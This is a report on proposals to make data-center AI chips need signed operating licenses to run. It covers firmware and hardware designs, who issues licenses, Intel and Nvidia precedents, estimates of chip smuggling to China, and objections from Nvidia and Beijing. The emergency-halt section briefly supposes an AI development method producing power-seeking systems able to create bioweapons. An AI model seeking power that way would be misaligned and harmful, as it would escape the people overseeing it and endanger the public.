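# Risks of license-checking servers in hardware compute governance

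## How a license-locked AI chip works

A license-locked AI chip is a processor that stops working, or slows drastically, unless it keeps receiving small, digitally signed license files. Researchers in compute governance (the study of how governments might steer AI through the computing hardware it needs) have proposed such chips so that a regulator could disable stolen or smuggled hardware, or halt AI training in an emergency, by not issuing the next file. No AI chip now on sale appears to require such a government-mandated license. If one did, its lawful owner would rely on the issuer of the files and the servers that deliver them for the chip's whole working life. How serious that reliance would be depends largely on engineering details, such as how long each file lasts and who holds the key used to sign it.

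### AI chips and the controls on their export

An AI chip is a specialized data-center processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of these chips. As of 2023, TSMC in Taiwan dominated the most advanced chip manufacturing, and only Samsung and Intel competed at that level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from the University of Chester, gives the usual reasons why regulators look at hardware: big training runs use so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and the number of operations a chip performs is a rough measure of what its owner can build with it. Training data and algorithms are much harder to restrict.

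The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the aim as limiting adversaries' use of the chips for military and surveillance purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions and keeps revising them. On January 13, 2026, it formalized the Trump administration's decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) examines this change.

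An export license from BIS is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad, and it applies at the border. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to verify who is using a chip after the sale, or to detect that someone has passed it on through a third country. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets.

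An operating license, unlike an export license, is a small digitally signed file that lets one chip run for a set amount of use, after which the chip needs a new one. A company could hold a valid export license for a chip that won't run because its operating license has expired. A smuggler might keep an illegally exported chip running by lying on applications for operating licenses.

Proposals for operating licenses often include attestation and location verification, which serve different purposes from licensing. Attestation is a signed report that proves a chip's identity and what software it is running. The H100 can already produce such reports, using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. Location verification estimates where a chip is, usually from how quickly it responds to a server at a known location. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a chip that responds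 within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari reports that the researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimate several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) groups attestation, location verification and operating licenses as hardware-enabled mechanisms, which manufacturers build into data-center AI hardware to serve security and governance goals. The operating license matters most to the chip's owner because it controls whether the chip runs, while the other two produce information. That information affects the license only if a designer chooses to link them, for instance by making a satisfactory location report a condition of the next operating license.

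### The 2024 firmware design, step by step

Two reports published in January 2024 proposed locking AI chips with renewable licenses, one by Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. Both surveyed a range of mechanisms but did not work out the detailed engineering. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer might deliver quickly, as an update to the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip checks its license itself, without a live connection.

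The license is a file containing a number of clock cycles (the ticks that time a processor's operations), the device ID of the one chip it is for, a license number, and a digital signature. The license issuer, which decides whether a chip gets a license, signs the file with a signing key, a secret number that only the issuer holds. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which the chip can use to verify signatures but not to create them. Changing the file, for example by adding a few zeros to the cycle count, makes the signature invalid.

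The chip then goes through the following routine:

1. At startup it verifies its own firmware and looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the device ID matches its own, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the cycle count is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature fits the issuer's public key.
3. If the license passes, the chip records the license number in protected memory and adds the cycles to its usage allowance, the amount of work it may still do. It then runs normally.
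4. As cycles go by, the chip subtracts them from the allowance. At zero it halts and returns to the search for a license. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for more and does no further computation.

The device ID check stops an owner from copying one license to thousands of chips, and the license number check stops them from reloading the same license every week instead of getting a new one. Because each new license must have a higher number than the last, the chip has to store only the highest number so far, not a list of every number it has used.

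Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and because they track time in use, which is a simple thing to write rules about. The paper's example license grants 10^15 of them. At a clock speed of 1.755 gigahertz, or 1.755 billion cycles a second, that comes to

10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9) ≈ 570,000 seconds,

which is about 158 hours, or 6.6 days. An owner running the chip around the clock would go through some 55 licenses a year. The interruptions needn't be noticeable, because the chip can hold several licenses in memory and move from one to the next. An owner who switches the chip off, however, loses whatever remains on the current license.

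The memory that records spent licenses is a less visible constraint. An outsider must not be able to reset it, so Petrie suggests eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn once and never restore. Petrie's rough guess is that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At one bit per license, a hundred bits would cover a hundred licenses of 6.6 days, or roughly 22 months of continuous running, and less if the chip restarts often. The proposed remedy is to put more cycles in each license. This works but weakens the control, because a regulator who wants to stop a particular chip by withholding licenses has to wait for the current one to run out.

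The license check works only if the chip runs genuine firmware. An owner who could load an altered copy, or an old copy from before the lock existed, could avoid the check. Two common security features guard against this. Secure boot lets the chip start only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Rollback protection keeps a counter on the chip that can only go up, and the chip rejects any firmware version below it. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions both features, so Petrie infers that H100s already in data centers could receive the lock as an update. The amount of spare protected memory on these chips is not public.

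Owners might also stockpile licenses in case the issuer stops granting them. To counter this, the issuer could require attestation, a signed report showing that the chip has used its earlier licenses, before granting more. Petrie accepts that some physical attacks with expensive equipment may succeed. The design is meant to prevent cheap attacks that would work on thousands of chips at once.

The paper allowed three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and perhaps a year until deployment. Petrie thought an operating license would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those limits had to distinguish mining from other work, while a license only has to turn a chip on or off.

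### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, so that an attacker can't defeat it in one place. Each block controls a minor task that the chip can't do without. One block might handle additions, and another might route data packets left or right according to the first digit of an address. If blocks stop performing their tasks, the overall computation comes out wrong, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the useful circuitry beside them.

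The blocks stop by default, and there is a practical reason for that. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown building, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. A chip that needs a regular "on" signal will stop there too. (People use "kill switch" for both arrangements. The term covers any means by which someone other than the owner can stop a chip, whether by sending a command or by withholding a license.)

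When the chip powers on, the usage allowance in every block is zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip sends the nonces to the license issuer, normally through the chip's owner. To approve a request, the issuer signs a license valid only for that nonce. The license goes back to the block, which checks the signature and raises its allowance by the stated amount. Each authorized operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block halts the logic it controls. The circuitry that carries nonces and licenses needs no special protection, because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted.

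With the firmware design, an owner could store next week's licenses in advance. In this design, a license works only with the nonce that one block has just produced, and the chip loses any accumulated allowance when the power goes off. Every restart therefore requires a new exchange with the issuer.

The nonces must be long enough never to repeat, or an old license would work again. Petrie proposes 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different values, and considers a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with every block receiving two licenses a day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 × 10^12 licenses. (The paper prints 36 × 10^12, apparently a slip by a factor of ten.) The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then around 10^-26, or 10^-25 with the printed figure, so the slip doesn't affect the argument. Under the same assumptions, the issuer would have to produce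 two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not review that many individually, so an automated system would have to sign them.

A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that the blocks can stay that small once designers add protection against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage, and cites smartcards and payment terminals, where such protection takes a good deal of space and effort. The doubt seems fair, but it doesn't rule out the design. If each block were ten times as large, ten thousand of them would take up about 5 percent of the chip, and a thousand would take up half a percent.

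The 2025 design also moves the issuer's public key out of the firmware and into the wiring of each block, where no later update can change it. This protects the key from tampering, but it also means that a chip's public keys can't be replaced if someone steals or destroys the issuer's matching private keys. Petrie also sketches blocks that use other kinds of cryptography, or none, so that a flaw in one algorithm would not unlock the whole chip.

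An update cannot add these features to existing chips. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace what is already installed. Operators of data centers that are deliberately cut off from outside networks may also object to the exchange of nonces, because it requires a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of data.

### RAND's softer landing

Both of these designs fail closed, meaning that a chip stops working if it can't complete a license check. (If the lock failed open, the chip would keep working.) Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a middle option, a version of offline licensing in which, according to Ansari, a chip drops to 1 percent of its computational performance when its license expires.

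A chip throttled to 1 percent of its full speed is nearly useless for training a model. A hundred of them would do the work of one unthrottled chip, and a job that should take a week would take almost two years. The remaining speed probably helps technicians more than AI developers, because a chip that still responds is easier to diagnose and to supply with a new license than one that has shut down completely. A business that depends on the chip's full speed would be little better off than if the chip had shut down.

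RAND's report also suggests metering, in which the manufacturer adds logic that compares a chip's usage counts with a limit written into the license. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power consumption, among other things. Ansari considers metering the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers built those counters for debugging and anyone can access them through the firmware.

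### Who decides, who signs, who delivers

A licensing scheme has to assign four jobs, which are deciding whether a chip should get a license, signing the license, delivering it, and writing the firmware that checks it. Whether Nvidia or the government could switch off your chips depends on how the scheme divides these jobs.

In the 2024 design, the license issuer is a regulator, which decides whether to grant each license. Chip owners apply to it directly, and it may ask who they are, where the chips are and what they want to do with them. A manufacturer could make these decisions instead, but Petrie advises against it, arguing that a company worried about bad publicity would be reluctant to turn customers down. The regulator also signs the licenses with a key that the manufacturer never sees, so the manufacturer can't approve one by accident. The paper raises the possibility of requiring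 signatures from several regulators, or from two thirds of an approved group.

Petrie would let manufacturers distribute the signed license files, since they already have servers and a regulator may not want the technical burden of running a reliable service for very large numbers of chips. The manufacturer's server can't forge a license because it lacks the signing key, but it can fail to deliver one, which has the same effect on the chip as a refusal. However, a signed file is valid no matter who delivers it, so if the server is down, the regulator can send the same license by email.

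The manufacturer routinely writes and signs the chip's firmware. In the 2024 design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, which is protected from alteration only by the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer could therefore issue an update that replaces the regulator's key or removes the license check, and the change would take effect on any chip that installed it. Petrie warns that the manufacturer's signing key needs as much protection as the regulator's, and that an employee might slip in a back door, but the company itself could also make these changes. A regulator that adopted the firmware design would have legal authority over the licenses but would still depend on the manufacturer's honesty, and the chip's owner would have to trust both.

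The 2025 design wires the public key into the silicon, which takes that power away from whoever writes the firmware. Outsiders must instead trust the people who design and manufacture the chip, and can check their work only by auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Petrie doesn't specify who would issue the licenses, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

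### What "offline" does and doesn't mean

In the 2024 design, "offline" refers only to the license check. A chip can verify a license without a network connection, which is an advantage over schemes in which the chip must contact a server every time it starts. This suits data centers that keep their machines disconnected for security. Their operators could collect the device IDs, send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal, and bring the licenses back in on a storage device.

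Licenses stocked in advance still run out, and only the issuer can make new ones. An owner with a month's supply can go a month without hearing from the issuer, and then the chip stops. The issuer also decides how large the supply is. Petrie wants it large enough to spare owners needless paperwork but small enough that regulators can still halt chips in an emergency. These aims conflict, because a supply that would keep a lawful user's chips running through a long failure on the issuer's side would keep an unlawful user's chips running through a shutdown for just as long.

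The label fits the 2025 design less well. That design doesn't need a permanent connection either, but a block can't accept a license that the issuer prepared before seeing its nonce, so the nonce has to go out to the issuer and the license has to come back. The firmware design has a fallback that works similarly. If a chip lacks protected memory for recording used licenses, it can generate a request containing random data each time it boots and wait for the issuer's signed reply.

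### Commercial precedents

Companies have sold processors with license-controlled features before, for commercial reasons. The most common example in this literature is Intel On Demand, also known as Software Defined Silicon. Intel shipped Xeon server processors containing specialized circuits, such as its QuickAssist and Data Streaming accelerators, that customers could pay to activate later. TweakTown described two payment options, a one-time fee and metered billing based on consumption. Customers who didn't pay could still use the processor, but without these extra features.

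Ansari, writing in April 2026, repeats RAND's comparison of offline licensing to Intel On Demand and calls the product commercially viable. That was already out of date. Intel archived the project's public code repository on November 10, 2025 and no longer plans to support it, as TechSpot reported. Most of the documentation also disappeared, which Tom's Hardware read as a sign that Intel had given up on the idea. Intel On Demand still shows that a large manufacturer can ship a server chip with license-activated features, but it is now weak evidence that customers will accept them.

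Nvidia's licensing of virtual GPUs, already in daily use, is a closer match. A virtual GPU is a share of a physical graphics processor that an operator assigns to a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, the virtual machine borrows a license from a license server over the network when it boots and returns it when it shuts down. If it can't get a license, it still starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the driver caps the frame rate at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its chips and the basis of most AI software. After 24 hours, the cap drops to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working.

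Customers can choose where the license server runs. VMware's guidance on deploying Nvidia's AI software describes two options. The Cloud License Service runs on Nvidia's licensing portal, which the customer's machines must be able to reach over the internet. The Delegated License Service runs inside the customer's data center with no connection to Nvidia, but an administrator must manually download licenses from Nvidia's portal and load them onto the server. Even with the offline option in this existing commercial product, the customer still gets every license from Nvidia.

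Nvidia's licensing only partly resembles that of a license-locked chip. Nvidia enforces these licenses in driver software, and for some kinds of deployment only through the user agreement, with no technical lock. It uses them to collect fees on particular products. A company that buys H100s and trains models on them directly does not have to borrow a license to keep them running.

### How close the AI-chip versions are

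Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms have no clear route to being built. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

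| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hardware off-switches, such as the security blocks | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of a chip | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Compute licensing that hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation tied to renewable licenses | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to resist determined adversaries |
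| Location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |

Every mechanism in the table that can by itself stop a chip is rated "requires R&D" or lower, while those that mostly report on a chip are closer to use. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to fully develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had them.

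That seems to conflict with the 2024 claim that a firmware lock could be ready within a year. Part of the disagreement is about how secure the lock must be. Petrie asked how fast a manufacturer could ship something useful against ordinary theft and smuggling, and conceded that physical attacks would beat it. Ansari's ratings concern hardware that could withstand well-funded opponents, including states. A willing manufacturer may well need only months to build a basic firmware lock, but none is known to have built one, so the estimate is untested.

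For chips now on sale, the closest thing Nvidia offers to a license lock is a monitoring service that lets data-center operators track the location and condition of their AI chips. The service is optional software that customers install themselves, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*, which draws on a Reuters report. Wccftech reports that Nvidia confirmed the service has no kill switch. Chips work normally without the software.

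## The case for chips that need a license to run

Nvidia's monitoring software can't stop a chip that has gone missing, and the argument for operating licenses starts from that gap. It has four steps:

1. Export controls have little hold on a chip after the sale.
2. Smugglers move controlled chips to China in large numbers.
3. Tracking can reveal a diversion, but the chip keeps working for whoever has it.
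4. A chip that needs regular renewals loses most of its value when someone diverts it, so fewer people will try.

The evidence for smuggling is good, although its scale is uncertain. Whether a diverted chip would really lose its value is untested.

### After the sale

BIS relies on exporters to check buyers against its Entity List of blacklisted organizations. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts smugglers' likely profits from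 just three reported cases at $140 million, more than double the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcement.

Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, points out that export controls do not make a chip less dangerous once someone has smuggled it. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted chips that would not boot unless properly licensed under export controls. He warned that the United States would otherwise discover at some point that the Chinese military was designing weapons on large arrays of these chips. A boot lock is harder to build than tracking, but Foster thought talks with chipmakers about both should begin.

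### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch puts the total smuggled to China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's total. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Newer chips count for more than one, so Epoch's median for physical chips is lower, at about 466,000.

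Epoch used two methods. For the diversion estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. One is an alleged scheme by Supermicro cofounder Wally Liaw to route $2.5 billion of servers to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia later cataloged about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and the whereabouts of the rest are unclear.

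The estimate of total smuggling depends more on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators catch, than on any other assumption. Epoch's median guess is 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The true total is only a quarter larger than the known total if the rate is 80 percent, but ten times the known total if it is 10 percent.

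For the resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so journalists can find the dealers and talk to them. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the diversion estimate. Averaging the two estimates narrowed the final range, probably too much, since some of the same chips may appear in both.

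CNAS had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. All three estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model.

Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though trade statistics sometimes disagree for innocent reasons. Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million (C4ADS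 2026).

It is hard to dispute that tens of thousands of chips have been smuggled. Hundreds of thousands is plausible, perhaps likely, but that figure depends on unproven allegations and a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

### What a lock adds to tracking

Location verification would at least narrow BIS's search. Tim Fist, a coauthor of several of the CNAS papers, told Reuters that officials could separate chips that very likely haven't been smuggled from those that deserve investigation. A smuggler can defeat the check by taking a chip offline. That raises an alarm, but the chip still works, and the smugglers may already be gone. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

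A lock would also leave the buyer with a chip that stops working. Burga's figures imply a price of about $25,000 for an H100. If the chip loses its value evenly over a useful life of five years, one that reaches China with one of Petrie's 6.6-day licenses left would deliver about $90 worth of computing before it stopped. A month of stored licenses would raise that to about $410, and a year's worth would raise it to $5,000, enough to make some smuggling worthwhile again.

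All of this assumes the issuer learns about the diversion. A front company could keep requesting licenses for chips it no longer has and carry the license files to China. Petrie suggests random inspections, so that a regulator could stop licensing any chips found missing. CNAS would pair licensing with location verification for the same reason. An operating license is a way to act on what tracking and inspections find, but without them it would stop few smugglers who are willing to lie.

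*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the more modest claim that periodic authorization, as a supplement to export controls and inspections, would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work over the long term. This claim is easier to defend because authorization doesn't have to disable every smuggled chip.

### Narrower bans

BIS can't tell who holds a chip after export, so it restricts whole countries, including many harmless buyers. Supporters think locks would let BIS be more selective. Under rules from January 2025, a firm in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export license. Burga proposes cutting the limit to 200 in countries prone to smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features, which might include location verification or operating licenses. If the features failed, the controls would be no looser than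 before.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote after a 2024 workshop, suggests that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing existing bans, and that sparing additional countries from new bans seems more achievable.

Supporters disagree about whether China should get these chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, suggested that the Commerce Department might reward secure designs by relaxing its policy toward lower-risk Chinese customers. Burga says even the more secure chips should not go to China or Russia, because a determined state might break the protections. Burga's position fits the evidence better, at least until someone has built such protections and paid experts to attack them.

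### Emergency halts and treaties

The same lock could in principle stop lawful users during an emergency. Petrie imagines a leading lab discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can create bioweapons. A regulator could then stop issuing licenses. If each license lasted 6.6 days, renewal dates were evenly spread, and owners had no stockpiled licenses, half the chips would stop within about 3.3 days and the rest within a week.

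That is slow for an emergency. A government can also order a known data center within its borders to shut down, and Petrie agrees that direct physical control is the most straightforward method. The lock would matter most for chips that no cooperative government can reach or whose location nobody knows.

Two countries might both prefer a treaty limiting a dangerous kind of AI development, but each fears that the other will cheat and pull ahead. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if chips enforced the limit, each country could be more confident that the other was complying. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) develops this idea with a separate processor on each AI chip, which would let others verify claims about the chip's past and future behavior. Aarne and Petrie expect its most distinctive benefits to be in international governance. CNAS adds that only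 a few allied countries host the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only a few would have to agree to put the mechanism in every new leading-edge chip.

### Why supporters accept an issuer

Petrie considers regular license renewals a tolerable burden because large companies own most AI chips and can handle the paperwork, most of which software could automate. According to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues, high-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule limited to them would not affect ordinary computers. O'Gara and colleagues would apply the rules to the handful of developers who train leading models, some on more than 100,000 H100s. But universities and startups also use these chips, and a lock built into every chip would affect them unless the license issuer treated them differently.

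Supporters also argue that licensing is less intrusive than some alternatives, because an issuer doesn't need to see an owner's code or data, or have a hidden way into the machine. CNAS contrasts well-designed mechanisms with the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a back door for government access to private data. It also says that offline licensing does not imply the power to shut chips down at will, and that it doesn't advocate such a power. However, an issuer can still stop a chip from running by not renewing its license when the current one runs out.

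The best argument for chips that need a license to run is that some buyers may otherwise get no chips at all. A company in a country that the US government suspects of tolerating smuggling might reasonably prefer a license-locked H100 to an export ban.

### What CNAS asked Washington to do

The January 2024 CNAS report recommended an executive order creating a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to put these mechanisms in all export-controlled data-center AI chips. The Commerce Department would promise chip companies access to export markets if they built specified security features. NIST would coordinate research outside the companies, such as work on tamper-proof enclosures, while other agencies would run bug bounties and hire experts to attack the designs. Export permissions would widen as confidence in the hardware's security grew. The report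 also called for common standards with allies and urged chip companies to start early. It noted that governments would not have to use the features as soon as they became mandatory.

By December 2024, CNAS was asking for research funding, security standards and conditional export licensing, starting with location verification. Its six proposals in June 2025 included location verification, a whistleblower program and a 64 percent budget increase for BIS, but no operating licenses. CNAS seems to have left these out because it judged that they weren't ready, since its December paper had described offline licensing as a possible later step.

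### Whether the lock holds against a state

CNAS distinguishes attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to hide, and those who spend heavily and don't care about being discovered. Smuggled chips in China could easily end up with the last kind, since Chinese law doesn't forbid the trade. Petrie designed the thousands of embedded security blocks mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie's "ambitious" threat model is a state that has the chips in its possession.

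A billion dollars spread over 466,000 smuggled chips comes to only about $2,100 each, well below the price of an H100. Spending it would pay off if it bought a software flaw that worked on every chip, but probably not if each chip needed thousands of separate physical edits. Petrie notes that the most common tools for editing finished circuits can't resolve features as small as those on current AI chips, and a mix of block designs would limit what one flaw could unlock. These are good reasons to expect a hardware lock to be expensive to break at scale. The firmware version offers much less protection, and neither has faced a real attack.

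### Chips made without the lock

The new owners of chips that smugglers have already delivered won't install an update that locks them. A lock on American designs also doesn't affect Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of them from domestic manufacturers or rented remotely from data centers abroad. US rules generally permit the rentals. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is a little under a quarter of the 2.8 million.

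Chinese production is also growing. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, though Epoch AI judged that defects and splitting the supply among many developers would hold back large-scale training. In September 2025, Transformer reported plans to triple China's AI chip output in 2026. It also quoted the historian Chris Miller, who considered Nvidia's newest chips far better than anything China could make.

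Supporters need that advantage to last. Aarne and colleagues' timetable for development and deployment totals 5.5 to 8 years, so a program that began now would cover enough chips between 2032 and 2034.

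## The case against remote control over sold chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers move the company's chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Of the remedies, Nvidia has most bluntly opposed chips that someone other than their owner can stop. Critics with less money at stake share many of its objections, and some of these apply to operating licenses even where Nvidia's own wording doesn't.

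### A permanent flaw

NVIDIA's fullest statement of its position is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published in August 2025. His main argument is that a built-in way to disable a chip creates a single point of failure, because anyone who gains control of it can stop the chip. Security engineers normally layer their safeguards so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. If the mechanism is part of the hardware, the owner can't remove it. Reber contrasts this with Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that researchers discovered in ordinary computer processors. Governments and companies hurried to deal with those, whereas a kill-switch mandate would require companies to build a weakness in.

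Reber also lists machines that contain Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100), including CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, casino machines and game consoles. Most of these fall outside the proposals, because Petrie and CNAS would lock data-center AI chips. A GPU inside a scanner would need no license, though a hospital might still depend on one indirectly if it sends its scans to a cloud service that runs on locked chips. A stronger version of Reber's point is that thousands of otherwise unconnected organizations would come to rely on the same license issuer. A backup data center wouldn't protect them, because its chips would need licenses from that issuer too.

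Nvidia had a lot of money at stake when it published this. Chinese regulators had questioned the company a week earlier, and it had recently said that its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without a halt to sales of its H20 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The statement came out in English and Chinese, so it could reassure Chinese customers and also help Nvidia lobby American lawmakers. Nvidia also fights restrictions unrelated to kill switches. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that in 2025 Nvidia led lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give US companies first claim on AI chips before they could go to China. The company has since given some ground on tracking, and plans to make some foreign cloud providers use its location software, according to The Standard's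 *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Nvidia's rivals and opponents have interests as well. Chinese chipmakers gain when the Chinese government distrusts American hardware, and CSIS expects that European and Israeli firms could market themselves as neutral suppliers. American lawmakers who want to hold back China's military have a reason to give less weight to the downsides for foreign customers. Reber's engineering argument may be right regardless of what Nvidia earns from it, but his warning about lost trust is partly a seller's forecast of its own sales, so it needs to be checked against what buyers have done.

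### Beijing and the H20

China's government warned about foreign off-switches before Nvidia's statement. On July 21, 2025, its Ministry of State Security said that manufacturers might use back doors in foreign chips to control devices remotely. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for China with computing power reduced to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It identified no specific flaw. Nvidia replied that its chips gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), which translated the notice, adds that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons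 as a penalty.

American proposals had therefore given Beijing grounds to distrust Nvidia before anyone was known to have built a lock. It's harder to say whether they reduced Nvidia's sales. In August, Chinese authorities sent companies letters that discouraged but did not ban use of the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). In September, the regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Chinese regulators later blocked imports of the more powerful H200 too, even though Washington had cleared it, according to Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy*.

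Fear of a shutdown was only one of the reasons purchases changed. The people who described the August letters said that Beijing also wanted companies to move to domestic chips, and in some letters it asked firms why they hadn't. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher at RAND, thought Beijing was reserving enough demand to absorb everything Huawei could make while letting companies buy H20s to cover the rest. Mahadik says Beijing blocked the H200 to protect its domestic industry. Beijing had also acted against an American chipmaker on security grounds two years before the H20 dispute. In 2023 the memory-chip maker Micron failed a Chinese security review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

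Chinese companies mostly still wanted the chips. Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese firms to run advanced AI models. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's China-region revenue from less powerful chips still came to $2.4 billion, Eastland reports. US chipmakers had won approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 such chips, including H200s, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), though approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered. Other buyers paid smugglers. But none of these chips is known to have had a lock, so the sales show at most that suspicion alone didn't outweigh price and performance. A lock that everyone knew about might still outweigh them.

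### Buyers in friendlier countries

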